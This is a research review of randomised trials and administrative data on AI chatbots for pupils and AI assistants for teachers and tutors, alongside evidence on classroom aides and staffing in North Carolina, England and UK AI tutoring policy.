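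Other experiments have randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, these learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on a later test than others using the same AI tool. The comparison between the two Turkish chatbots is one of the four. In one of the other two experiments, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores.

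One of the six experiments took place in English schools. According to Walker and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages of text by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than pupils who used only the chatbot. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

It is less clear why an ordinary chatbot harmed learning in Turkey and helped it in the United States. The US experiment used a better model and older students with high grades, and these differences may have mattered. The difference in tasks is another plausible reason. A maths problem has one answer, which a pupil can copy in seconds, while a student facing an unfamiliar topic has many questions that a chatbot can usefully answer. A time limit can't explain the difference in results, because both experiments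 had one.

### When AI saves study time

The American students could not leave early, and those with AI spent as long on the task as those without it. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't show that widespread use of AI would raise learning, because many students probably use it to save time.

Walker and colleagues report an experiment in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation and controlled how long they spent on it. Students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours, while those with traditional resources spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less per hour or studied for fewer hours.

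A study of Chinese secondary pupils gives some support to the second explanation. Contractor and Reyes report that AI lowered exam scores mainly among pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as those without it scored just as well. Pupils chose their own speed, so the fast finishers may have differed in other ways.

A much larger set of data on study time comes from ALEKS, an American maths program that adapts to each student. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require working with a plot on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college courses and 31% in high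 school courses. It fell by only 9% in middle school courses and did not detectably change in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI.

The researchers also looked at a version of ALEKS that colleges use to place new students in maths courses. In supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of success to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% chance to about 74%.

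Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could easily explain both results. The rise in unsupervised tests is convincing evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching. But the two results could have separate causes. New students might have become worse at word problems for another reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, and also used AI in unsupervised tests.

The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the practice records and test results come from different groups of students. The fall in supervised tests rests on only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study makes it very likely that older students have changed how they practise, but it is much weaker evidence that they have learned less as a result.

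### Whether answers themselves do harm

An experiment with GPT-5 suggests that an AI tutor need not always withhold the answer, although the Turkish trial, which used a much older model, might suggest that it should. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American college students online to learn a principle for designing lessons with words and pictures. The students answered 13 questions and could revise their answers after feedback from the AI.

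A lottery decided what kind of feedback students received. One group immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. The other first received encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer only if they continued to struggle. On the final test, students who saw the answer immediately averaged 11.2 points out of 20, compared with 10.4 for those who received hints first, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

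Students with hints reported feeling more encouraged and independent, and making more mental effort. They took about as long overall as the other group but submitted three or more answers to more of the questions, and scores were lower among students who did this often. Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed through the hints to reach the answer. That part of the explanation is uncertain because students chose how often to resubmit.

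The main difference from the Turkish experiment is that every student had to submit an answer before seeing the correct one, so the AI's answer could not replace the student's own attempt. The explanation then showed why that attempt was right or wrong. Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot could ask for the solution before thinking about the problem.

Worked solutions in maths can also help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 participants. Scores rose by 17% among those given solutions written by ChatGPT, compared with about 2% among those who practised without help.

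The harm therefore probably comes from answers replacing the pupil's own effort, not from the answers themselves. But making people wait or try first doesn't reliably improve learning. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 97 American graduate students, some of whom had to write their own debugging hints before they could see the AI's. Those students did no better on later tests than students who could ask the AI immediately. In a German experiment with 334 university students, those who could use a chatbot throughout learned more than those who had to wait ten minutes, and both groups did better than students with only a textbook.

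One possible reason is that a compulsory attempt can be a careless guess, while a motivated student often thinks first without being told to. A better experiment would give pupils the same answers and explanations either before or after a serious attempt, then test them some weeks later.

Advice on how to study may not be enough to change what pupils do. Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, tested this with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 who used a chatbot to study physics or English. Some received prompts about why the material was useful, others received prompts about learning strategies, and the rest used standard ChatGPT. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, pupils were assigned to the groups at random, and neither kind of prompt improved their knowledge, effort or use of strategies.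 The strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to them. All three groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or harmed.

Fütterer and colleagues added prompts that gave general advice, whereas the Turkish teachers wrote hints for particular problems. This may partly explain why only the Turkish hints made a difference, though the German pupils may also have been less tempted to copy.

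### What pupils may fail to learn

Any deskilling in these experiments mostly means that pupils failed to develop a skill, rather than lost one. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot gained less from practice than their schoolmates, but there is no evidence that they became worse at maths. If AI did cause the fall in college placement scores, that was probably also because students never learned to solve word problems.

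AI help might also make pupils less persistent, which could harm their learning beyond the topic they used AI for. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three randomised experiments by another team in which AI help improved people's work in maths and reading, but made them give up sooner and do worse on later tasks without it.

Teachers may find such problems hard to see. In Turkey, a teacher who looked only at practice marks would have thought that the class with hints knew more than twice as much as the class with textbooks. Copied answers can also mislead adaptive programs such as ALEKS, which uses a student's answers to estimate what the student has mastered and so can move on too soon. Like the teacher who rarely opened the English aide's folders, a teacher or program may choose the next task with little information about what the pupil can do alone.

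Most of this research involves adults. In Walker and colleagues' review, 25 of the 42 studies of AI for learners included only university students or other adults. Contractor and Reyes studied only college students, as did Cao and colleagues, and Rismanchian and colleagues' test results come from students about to start college. Younger pupils have less practice at judging whether they have understood something, and they may have less reason to care about a skill they won't need for several years.

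The experiments are also short. Cao and colleagues' students practised for 20 to 40 minutes and took the test straight afterwards. The Turkish trial ran over a term, but pupils took each exam at the end of the session in which they had practised, so nobody knows whether the 17% loss lasted until the following week. The Brazilian experiment had the longest delay before testing of those described here, at 45 days.

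## Randomised trials that gave teachers and tutors an AI assistant

An AI assistant for staff affects pupils only through the adult who uses it. It takes up none of the pupils' time, so it can't displace time with the teacher, as an aide or an AI tutor can. But it can change the value of a minute with the teacher (*qT* in the earlier formula), because a teacher who uses it may prepare better lessons or may put less thought into them.

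Walker and colleagues found only 12 studies with strong causal evidence on AI for educators, compared with 42 on AI for learners. Two of the 12 had opposite results for the staff who most needed help. American tutors with low ratings taught better when an AI assistant suggested what to say next. In Turkey, a tool that could write whole lessons lowered the exam scores of weaker teachers' pupils.

### Suggestions during a tutoring session

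In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a tool for people who teach maths by text chat. They worked with the tutoring company FEV Tutor and a large school district in the southern United States. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button on the screen for help. The tool then sends the lesson topic and the latest messages, with names removed, to a language model.

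The tutor then sees three possible replies, each based on a different teaching strategy. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new version, ignore all three or pick another strategy from a list. The strategies in Wang and colleagues' 2024 version include a worked example, a similar problem and a simpler question. Pupils see only what the tutor sends.

Language models often give the answer away when asked to help a pupil. To avoid this, the researchers used earlier work in which experienced teachers thought aloud while responding to pupils' mistakes. They turned the teachers' reasoning into instructions for the model, so tutors do not need to know how to write good prompts.

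The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024. Tutors got the tool by lottery, and the analysis covers 388 who had it and 395 who did not. The tutors were full-time employees who had worked at the company for about two years on average, and all had already been trained in how to respond to mistakes. Their 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level on the state test.

Each lesson had a short test, called an exit ticket, which pupils had to pass before starting the next topic. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor didn't. The difference was largest for the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose pupils' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. For the least experienced tutors, the pass rate rose from 61% to 68%. With the tool, weaker tutors' pupils passed about as often as stronger tutors' pupils did without it.

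These figures measure the effect of being offered the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 14 implies tutors used it in only about 29% of the sessions in which they had it. The 14-point estimate is right only if the tool made no difference in the other sessions, but tutors may have learned something from the extra training they received in using it.

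The tool also slightly changed how tutors taught. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, and tutors without it gave more generic encouragement. In interviews, 18 of the tutors generally found the tool helpful, but some said its suggestions were "too smart" and they had to simplify them for the child.

Scores on the year-end maths test did not measurably improve. The trial had little chance of detecting a change, because the platform matched pupils with a tutor each time they logged in, so many had sessions both with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues calculate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 SD, the gain associated with passing about one more exit ticket in the year. This assumes that passing the extra ticket causes the higher score, but pupils who pass more exit tickets may simply be better at maths.

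Even a gain this small could be worthwhile, because the tool costs about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a year of coaching from a human expert. Trials of human tutoring have found larger average effects for teachers and aides than for volunteers. A cheap way to improve weak tutors could therefore be particularly useful to programmes that can't afford experienced staff.

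### A broad assistant for Turkish teachers

The Turkish tool was much less specialised. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial in a chain of middle and high schools. A lottery gave some teachers a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could help with planning, assessment, feedback, administration and adapting work for different pupils. The others carried on as usual. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, some of the teachers with the chatbot also received weekly reminders showing how much they had used it. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools.

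FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* also reports that the schools were private and that the trial lasted ten weeks in spring 2025. The designers had adapted the chatbot to Turkey's national curriculum, so a poor match with the syllabus is unlikely to explain the results.

In about two-thirds of their conversations with the chatbot, the teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses. They asked much less often how to deal with a misconception or adapt a lesson for different pupils. The median conversation contained two prompts.

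Pupils whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Walker and colleagues note that nobody had told the pupils that their teachers were using AI, so the fall was not simply a reaction to an AI label.

Average exam scores did not change significantly. But among pupils of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. An outside body ran the exams, so the fall in scores can't be due to harsher marking by those teachers. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no clear harm and may have gained slightly.

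The average result matches the first forecast, which covers a helper added without any change in people's tasks. The average doesn't show that some pupils did worse, just as class averages can fail to show displacement. The losses under weaker teachers resemble the harm Deal and Stone thought aides might do because beginners have trouble making good use of a second adult.

### Why the weaker teachers' pupils may have lost ground

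Sungu told The Hechinger Report that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch". He suspects that stronger teachers revise the chatbot's output for their class, while weaker teachers are more likely to use it unchanged. On motivation, he thinks AI materials lack a teacher's personal style and make lessons more uniform and a bit more boring.

De Bruyckere (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, gives more weight to the thinking that teachers skip. To write a lesson, a teacher has to choose and order examples and predict where pupils will go wrong. Teachers who receive a finished lesson may not have done any of this when a pupil asks an unexpected question.

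These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials that teachers used. The chat logs show that teachers rarely asked the chatbot for changes, but not whether they rewrote its output themselves, which many English teachers in a later trial did.

The results for weaker teachers may also partly reflect their pupils. The researchers identified these teachers by their pupils' lower marks before the trial, so some may be good teachers with weak pupils. Weak pupils might find AI materials harder to follow, whoever teaches them. English teachers found that ChatGPT's usual writing style was too dense for many pupils aged 11 to 13.

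The exams might also have missed changes among stronger pupils. Scores were already very high in both groups, so good pupils had little room to improve. If the questions were easy enough, a small fall in their understanding might not have shown up in their scores. The harm may therefore have been more widespread, or the benefit to good teachers larger, than the exam results suggest.

Teachers without the chatbot were free to use other AI tools, so the trial compares this chatbot with whatever teachers chose to do on their own. Sungu thinks the trial may therefore have underestimated the harm. The comparison also makes it harder to explain why motivation fell most among pupils of teachers who already used AI heavily, since heavy users in the comparison group could keep using it too. Perhaps the chatbot led the heavy users who were given it to delegate even more.

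### How the two tools differed

The table compares the two trials. The Turkish figures come from Sungu and colleagues and from Kirschner.

| | Tutor CoPilot | Turkish chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the trial | 783 online maths tutors | 193 classroom teachers |
| Length | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| What the AI mostly wrote | The tutor's next message | Lecture notes, exercises and exams |
| Average result | Exit-ticket passes up from 62% to 66% | No significant change in exam scores; motivation down 0.11 SD |
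| Result for weaker staff | Passes up from 56% to 65% | Exam scores down 0.129 SD |

One difference between the trials is what the AI replaced. Novice tutors at FEV Tutor often responded to a mistake by saying "Incorrect" or giving the answer, so a reasonable suggestion from the AI could easily be better. The Turkish teachers would otherwise have prepared the lesson themselves or used other materials. Even if the chatbot's notes were as good as their own, they may have understood the chatbot's less well.

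Tutors could also judge the AI's work more easily than teachers could. A tutor who clicks the button has just read the pupil's mistake, sees a suggestion of a sentence or two and finds out from the pupil's reply whether it worked. A teacher judging a whole lesson has to imagine how a class will respond next week, which is harder for someone with less experience.

Tutor CoPilot's designers also built expert judgement into the tool by basing its suggestions on experienced teachers' strategies. The Turkish teachers had to supply more of this judgement themselves, by deciding what to ask for and what to change.

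The trials also differ in their settings and tests. A tutor works with one pupil at a time, while a teacher has to keep a whole class interested. An exit ticket tests one lesson straight away, whereas an exam covers much more. The Turkish chatbot might have looked better on a short test of a single worksheet, and Tutor CoPilot has yet to show a benefit on a broad exam. The contrast therefore only suggests that narrow help is safer than broad delegation.

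Early results from Colombia suggest that a planning tool can work if it includes more guidance. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026, *Complementing Teachers*) are testing an AI planner called ShaIA in state secondary schools in poor areas of Bogotá. It encourages maths teachers to use different strategies for pupils with different needs, and the teachers also receive training. After about three months, pupils in schools offered the tool scored about 0.2 SD higher in maths.

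That figure comes from 29 of the 158 schools in the study, and the researchers did not choose the 29 at random. Comparing schools within the groups used for the lottery gives about 0.4 SD, but few groups had schools of both kinds left to compare. The estimate is uncertain because it changes this much with the method, and the researchers call it preliminary. If the result holds up in the final tests, a broad planning tool can raise learning when it comes with training and directs teachers' attention to differences between pupils. This would count against a rule that AI should never write lessons.

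### Planning time in England

Two English trials measured how much time AI saves. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13. A lottery assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT, with a guide to using it well, and the other half to avoid generative AI.

The later trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides free curriculum materials. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, which the teacher can refine. The comparison teachers could use any AI tool except Aila. The table's figures for Aila come from the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* and its press release.

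| | ChatGPT | Aila |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers and schools | 259 in 68 secondary schools | 464 in 108 primary schools |
| Date | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Weekly planning time without the tool | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Time as a share of the comparison group's | 69% | 76% |
| Lessons for which teachers used the tool | About a third | About 7% |

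The planning times differ so much between the trials partly because the ChatGPT trial counted only science lessons for two year groups, while the Aila trial covered all subjects.

The savings look large for tools that teachers used so little. If every lesson took equally long to plan, Aila would have saved 14 minutes a week, not 49, by eliminating the planning time for 7% of lessons. On the same assumption, ChatGPT would have had to remove more than 90% of the planning time for the lessons in which teachers used it to account for its saving.

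Teachers may have used the tools mainly for lessons that needed a lot of work. Primary teachers often adapt an existing plan, whereas Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch. But teachers also recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so those with AI may have recorded less time because they expected to save some. The Foundation rates both results as highly secure, so some saving is likely, but its size is less certain than it appears from the figures.

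Independent teachers judged samples of lesson materials and found no loss of quality in either trial. In the ChatGPT trial, the judges did not know the purpose of the project. However, Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, advise caution because teachers sent in fewer samples than hoped and could choose their best ones. Good materials also don't guarantee a good lesson, and neither trial reported whether pupils learned more or less.

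Use of both tools declined over the ten weeks. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but many preferred other AI tools or their existing plans. Fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning. An AI assistant can therefore save time without becoming an important part of a teacher's work. Such limited use seems unlikely to change pupils' results much.

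### What happened to the saved time

The benefit to pupils depends partly on what teachers do with the time they save. In the ChatGPT trial, some teachers spent it on other teaching tasks and others worked less. The reports don't include the number of minutes that went to each.

A saving of 49 minutes a week also amounts to only one and three-quarter minutes per pupil in a class of 28. Most planning takes place outside lessons, so teachers can't easily spend the saved time talking with pupils. They could use it to read pupils' work more closely or to prepare the next lesson better.

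A larger survey suggests that teachers often fill the time AI saves with other work. Kenney, in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, reports on a June 2026 poll of 1,033 British teachers by YouGov for BETT, an education technology show. Among teachers who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours. Another 55% worked the same hours, and 4% worked more.

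The difference between the first two figures may mean that AI makes the same working day less tiring. Teachers had also become less enthusiastic. The share who expected to use AI more in the coming year fell from 68% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The survey can't show what caused these answers, but they fit the reports from the trials better than the claim that AI will substantially shorten teachers' working week.

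Teachers with classroom aides also reported relief, even where supported pupils seemed to learn no more, and the fifth forecast is that teachers with AI assistants will do the same. The evidence so far is incomplete, because the English trials measured time but not learning, and the published results of the Turkish trial cover learning and motivation but not workload. In Turkey, teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while lighter users became more optimistic. Teachers' opinions may therefore become more reliable as they gain experience.

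In an encouraging trial reported by J-PAL, high schools in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo used an AI platform that gave pupils feedback on essays. Teachers spent more time on individual feedback, and pupils' writing improved. The AI's comments may have caused much of the improvement, so the trial does not show how much the teachers' extra attention added. It does show that teachers can spend time saved by AI on individual pupils.

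### Summaries of pupils' progress

Teachers can also use AI to see which pupils need help. Lim and colleagues tested this with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, a website for setting and marking maths work. All received reports on their pupils' assignments. For eight weeks, some could also ask for an AI summary that listed common gaps, named pupils who might need support and suggested what to review.

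Walker and colleagues report that pupils whose teachers had the summaries started and completed more assignments, but class scores on those assignments did not improve. This fits the fourth forecast, that help aimed at finishing work raises output more than learning, though here the AI helped the teachers rather than the pupils.

Average scores may also have understated what pupils learned. If the summaries prompted teachers to press pupils who rarely did their homework to hand it in, the extra assignments probably came from weaker pupils, whose marks could hold down the class average even if everybody had learned a little more. A test taken by the whole class would avoid this problem.

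The researchers found no clear change in what teachers did on the website either. Teachers may have acted on the summaries in class, where the website could not record it, for example by reading out the names of pupils with missing work.

An older study provides more direct evidence that information can change whom a teacher helps. In 2018, eight American teachers wore smart glasses that showed how each pupil was doing while a class worked with maths software. Walker and colleagues report that the glasses let teachers direct attention to struggling pupils and that the learning gap narrowed. This counts against the third forecast, that weaker pupils will lose contact with their teacher, at least when a tool is designed to direct the teacher to them. But the study covered only 60 minutes of work per pupil, and the technology predates current AI assistants.

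A summary could have the opposite effect if a teacher reads it instead of the pupils' work, as happened when some English teachers relied on aides to keep track of pupils. The summary may leave out the mistake that would have shown the teacher what a child misunderstood.

### More feedback on students' work

University trials provide some evidence on marking. Lu and colleagues studied 11 teaching assistants, who marked essays by 354 American economics students. For some essays, an AI assistant suggested comments based on the marking criteria, and the teaching assistants could use, edit or discard them. With the suggestions, the teaching assistants gave nearly twice as much feedback in about the same time, and their comments were of higher quality and covered more of the criteria.

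Students who received this feedback revised their essays better, but they did not score significantly higher on a later test. Like the Turkish pupils who practised with AI hints, they improved more on work done with help than on work they later did alone. One round of feedback, from a person or an AI assistant, may also be too little to affect a later test.

A similar trial in a machine learning course showed teaching assistants AI-drafted comments only after they had given a mark, so the comments could not influence it. The drafts made the teaching assistants about 11 percentage points more likely to write any feedback and led to longer comments. Time per character was similar, so the longer comments probably took more time in total.

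Both trials had only 11 teaching assistants, so a few unusually keen or careless ones could have affected the results. University teaching assistants also generally know the subject better than school aides do. But the division of work could apply in schools, since a teacher who has read an essay and decided on a mark can quickly tell whether a draft comment is right.

### Whether teachers lose skill

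No trial has yet measured whether teachers lose skill after months of using AI. The Turkish results show that some pupils did worse while their teachers had the chatbot, but those teachers may have prepared their lessons less carefully for ten weeks and then returned to their old methods without losing any skill.

An AI tool may take away practice that teachers need, and new teachers probably face the greatest risk because they still have the most to learn from planning. But the Education Endowment Foundation found that Aila helped most when teachers were newer to the profession or less confident in their knowledge of the subject or of teaching. The Foundation advises schools to consider whether an AI tool encourages teachers to hand over planning entirely, and how this might affect their expertise.

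The risk also depends on how often teachers use the tool. A teacher who uses Aila for 7% of lessons still gets plenty of practice planning the other 93%. The risk would be greater if a school required every lesson to begin with an AI plan. Poet and Aston found that teachers rarely asked ChatGPT to improve its first answer, so even frequent users may get little practice at criticising and revising a plan.

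The Tutor CoPilot results don't show that tutors learned to write good replies on their own, though the tool might build this skill by showing them such replies when they need them. Requests for pupils to explain their reasoning made up about 3% of tutors' messages, and the tool increased them by about a tenth. That is about 350 extra requests across the roughly 115,000 messages from tutors who had the tool. Tutors clicked on the tool more than 2,000 times, so copied suggestions could account for the whole increase.

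Other tools comment on a lesson after the teacher has taught it, much like the coaches in the Danish trial. Walker and colleagues describe a five-month trial in which 369 American maths and science teachers could record their lessons and receive automatic feedback on their questions. The teachers asked 20% more questions that probed pupils' thinking, but the researchers found no clear effect on how much pupils talked or reasoned. Teachers had to come up with these questions themselves, which makes it more likely that they learned from the feedback. But the researchers measured the change while the feedback was still available, so they could not tell whether the habit would last without it.

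Wang and colleagues plan to study whether tutors keep the skills they pick up from Tutor CoPilot. FEV Tutor's system matches pupils with tutors almost at random, which makes this simple to test. After a year, researchers could switch the tool off for a few weeks and compare its former users with tutors who had never had it. If the former users' pupils passed more exit tickets, the tutors would have learned something from the tool, whereas fewer passes would mean they had come to depend on it.

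## Budget and staffing records: who is replaced

In most trials, someone outside the school pays for the helper and sets rules on how the school uses the money. After the trial, a school that wants a helper has to give up something else to pay for one. Budgets and payrolls record these choices across whole states and over many years, though they rarely show what an aide did in class or why a post disappeared. They provide the best evidence on the sixth forecast, that helpers first added alongside existing staff end up replacing staff when money is short.

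### What North Carolina lost when it cut aides

North Carolina's schools employed 30,002 aides in 2008–09. The number later fell to 23,232, according to the public radio station WUNC, and Cumberland County went from about 800 to 400 in about three years. The recession was the main reason, but research played a part. *Teacher assistants are needed—now more than ever*, published by Brookings and written by researchers who studied these cuts, says state policymakers thought aides were a poor investment, largely because of Project STAR.

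North Carolina's funding rules let researchers measure the effects of the cuts. The state allots teaching posts to districts using a formula based on enrolment, and gives them a fixed sum per pupil for aides. A district can't get more of this basic funding because its pupils are struggling, so the usual bias in comparisons of aides is much weaker. The researchers followed the same districts from 2001 to 2012 and compared changes in funding with changes in test scores, adjusting for differences in pupils, teachers and the local economy.

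*Teaching Assistants and Nonteaching Staff* (Clotfelter, Hemelt and Ladd, 2016), an early version of the study, covered nearly 1,100 elementary schools. It counted only state-funded aides, because a district's decision to spend its own money might depend on how its pupils were doing. The average school had 5.2 teachers and 2.9 aides per 100 pupils, according to the Fordham Institute's review, *Whether teaching assistants improve student outcomes*. One more aide per 100 pupils raised reading scores by 0.009 SD and had essentially no effect on maths. Minority pupils gained more than white pupils in both subjects. Aides also slightly reduced absence and lateness, but not suspensions.

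The 2021 version by Hemelt and colleagues also found benefits in maths, though the reading results were stronger and more consistent. Effects were again larger for pupils of colour, and also in high-poverty schools. More pupils reached the state's proficiency standard. According to New America's *New Study Reveals Positive Impacts of Paraeducators on Student Achievement* (2021), the researchers suggest that aides may have helped pupils just below that standard, or given teachers more time to help them.

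The maths result is less certain than the final paper suggests. Education Week (2016) described a still earlier draft that reported gains of about 0.01 SD per additional aide in both subjects. The maths effect was therefore present in the first draft, absent from the second and present again in the published paper. All three versions come from the same project, so they aren't independent evidence.

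To compare these results with the randomised trials, suppose every class of 23 pupils gets a full-time aide, or 4.3 aides per 100 pupils. If each of those aides raises reading scores by 0.009 SD, the total gain is about 0.04 SD. The Tennessee trial could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two results are compatible. The Danish aides without a degree had about three times that effect on reading, though they spent fewer hours in class.

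The North Carolina estimate may be too low. The number of state-funded aides fell by more than 30% in seven years, a larger drop than in WUNC's total, which suggests that districts used other money to keep some aides. Losing a state-funded post would then harm pupils less than losing an aide. The calculation also assumes that the fourth aide per 100 pupils is as useful as the third. Still, as in Denmark, the gains were clearer in reading than in maths and larger for disadvantaged pupils. The size of the effect fits the first forecast, that general help has little effect on average.

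### Two aides for one teacher

When money was short, many North Carolina school districts cut aides and used the money to pay teachers. Tight budgets therefore don't always lead schools to replace expensive staff with cheaper helpers.

North Carolina schools could once use the money for an aide's post to hire a teacher of the youngest classes only if the post was vacant, according to a document from the state's General Assembly. A school therefore could not simply dismiss an aide to hire a teacher. Legislators gave districts more freedom in the 2013 fiscal year, according to *Districts already have TA budget flexibility*, an article on the non-profit news site EdNC.

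By 2014–15, more than 40 districts were moving aide money, mainly to pay teachers. Reports put the total at $42 million to $46 million, about an eighth of the $376 million the state provided for aides. Khrais (2015), in *NC Schools Look To Cover Teacher Salaries After Budget Changes*, reports that Wake County moved 12% of its aide money, Charlotte-Mecklenburg 36% and Cabarrus County 58%.

In *With NC Budget, Schools Can No Longer Hire Teachers With TA Money* (Khrais, 2015), principal Keith Faison described giving up two aides to pay for a technology teacher, who also trained staff and looked after the school's computers. As a result, none of the second-grade classes had an aide. Faison said the school needed both the technology teacher and the aides.

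In 2015, North Carolina senators proposed cutting the equivalent of more than 8,500 aides to pay for more teachers and smaller classes. Educators protested, and the final budget kept the aide money but banned districts from spending it on anything else. EdNC reports that schools found out after the year had started, when they had already hired staff. Cabarrus County lost the funding for about 80 teachers.

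*Teacher assistants: Rhetoric vs. reality*, a commentary on EdNC, accused districts of inconsistency for calling every aide essential while spending millions of dollars of aide money on teachers. But a school can reasonably value another teacher less than its first few aides and more than its last few, so the transfers show only what schools preferred at the margin.

They may also have been a mistake, at least for reading. Hemelt and colleagues found that a teacher raised scores more than an aide did, but that aides were cheap enough to be a cost-effective way to improve reading. A principal can't easily see this, because a gain of 0.009 SD is too small to notice in one school, whereas a lack of computer support is obvious.

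The sixth forecast needs correcting because a shortage of money in North Carolina put aides' jobs at risk before teachers'. But EdNC's *Aiding to leading?* (2025) reports that the state still employs over 20,000 aides.

### Cover lessons in England after 2003

England's schools shifted work from teachers to support staff while school budgets were growing. Under the 2003 workload agreement between the government, employers and most of the school unions, support staff took over clerical tasks and teachers got guaranteed planning time. The agreement also limited how often teachers had to cover for absent colleagues. Those classes still needed supervision, so schools used aides and created the job of cover supervisor, someone who looks after a class while pupils do work a teacher has set.

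Aides did not replace teachers in the national totals. Evans reports that the number of aides tripled between 1997 and about 2009 while the number of teachers rose by 10%, and that both have grown since 2011–12. American schools followed the same pattern. Superville (2014) reports in *Nonteachers Swell Districts' Payrolls* that their total staff grew by 84% between 1970 and 2010, and that aides accounted for most of the growth in nonteaching staff.

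These totals can't show how many more teachers schools would have hired if aides had not been available. They also don't show replacement within the school day, because an English school could employ as many teachers as before while a less qualified adult took some of their lessons. Evans reports that cover supervisors described going into lessons "blind". An officer of the union Unison said some were given a lesson from the school's intranet to teach and others had no materials. Only 35% of support staff had qualifications above GCSE level.

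Covering for absent teachers is now a normal part of an aide's job in England, and schools in Ghana also used their assistants this way. Aides can replace teachers like this without a budget crisis or a decision to cut posts, because a school that finds a teacher absent in the morning can use an aide already in the building.

An AI tutor could make it easier to cover a teacher's lessons, because a class can work on laptops while any adult supervises. A count of teachers would not show this change, so researchers would need timetables and a record of who was in the room.

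Recent cuts to aides have had causes other than AI. New America mentions that thousands of American aides lost their jobs in 2020, when schools moved to remote learning. In England, the number of aides was still rising in November 2025.

### Public money for AI tutors

The British government wants AI to provide tutoring that poorer families can't afford. Its January 2026 announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, says the plan could reach up to 450,000 pupils a year on free school meals in England. The government says the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. It bases its hopes on evidence that one-to-one tutoring adds about five months' progress, but that evidence comes from human tutors.

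The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* describes the pilot, in which companies work with teachers on tools for pupils aged 13 to 15. The tools cover English, maths, science and languages, and schools test them under teacher supervision. Eight suppliers won shares of a £2.88 million contract in June. They include Google, Eedi and Medly, whose tools had done well in small English trials. The government aims to make successful tools available nationally by the end of 2027.

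The Tutors' Association objects that nobody may be watching when a child uses the finished tool. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, says that designing a tool with teachers does not put an educator "in the loop" when a pupil uses it. Its president, John Nichols, adds that one teacher could not check every conversation in a class, and asks what happens if a child tells the AI about abuse. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney) also quotes the education department's top official, Susan Acland-Hood, who expects pupils to use the tools mainly outside the classroom, such as for homework.

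Her answer reduces one risk and increases the other, because an AI tutor used at home takes no time from the teacher, but an adult is least likely to be supervising there. The tutors who raised this concern have a commercial interest in human tutoring, but the trial evidence supports them, because the AI tutor that did well in the trial by Google and Eedi was under human supervision. The head of the Education Endowment Foundation called the evidence on AI tutoring "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). In a survey reported by Schools Week, only 14% of National Education Union members in English state schools supported AI tutoring.

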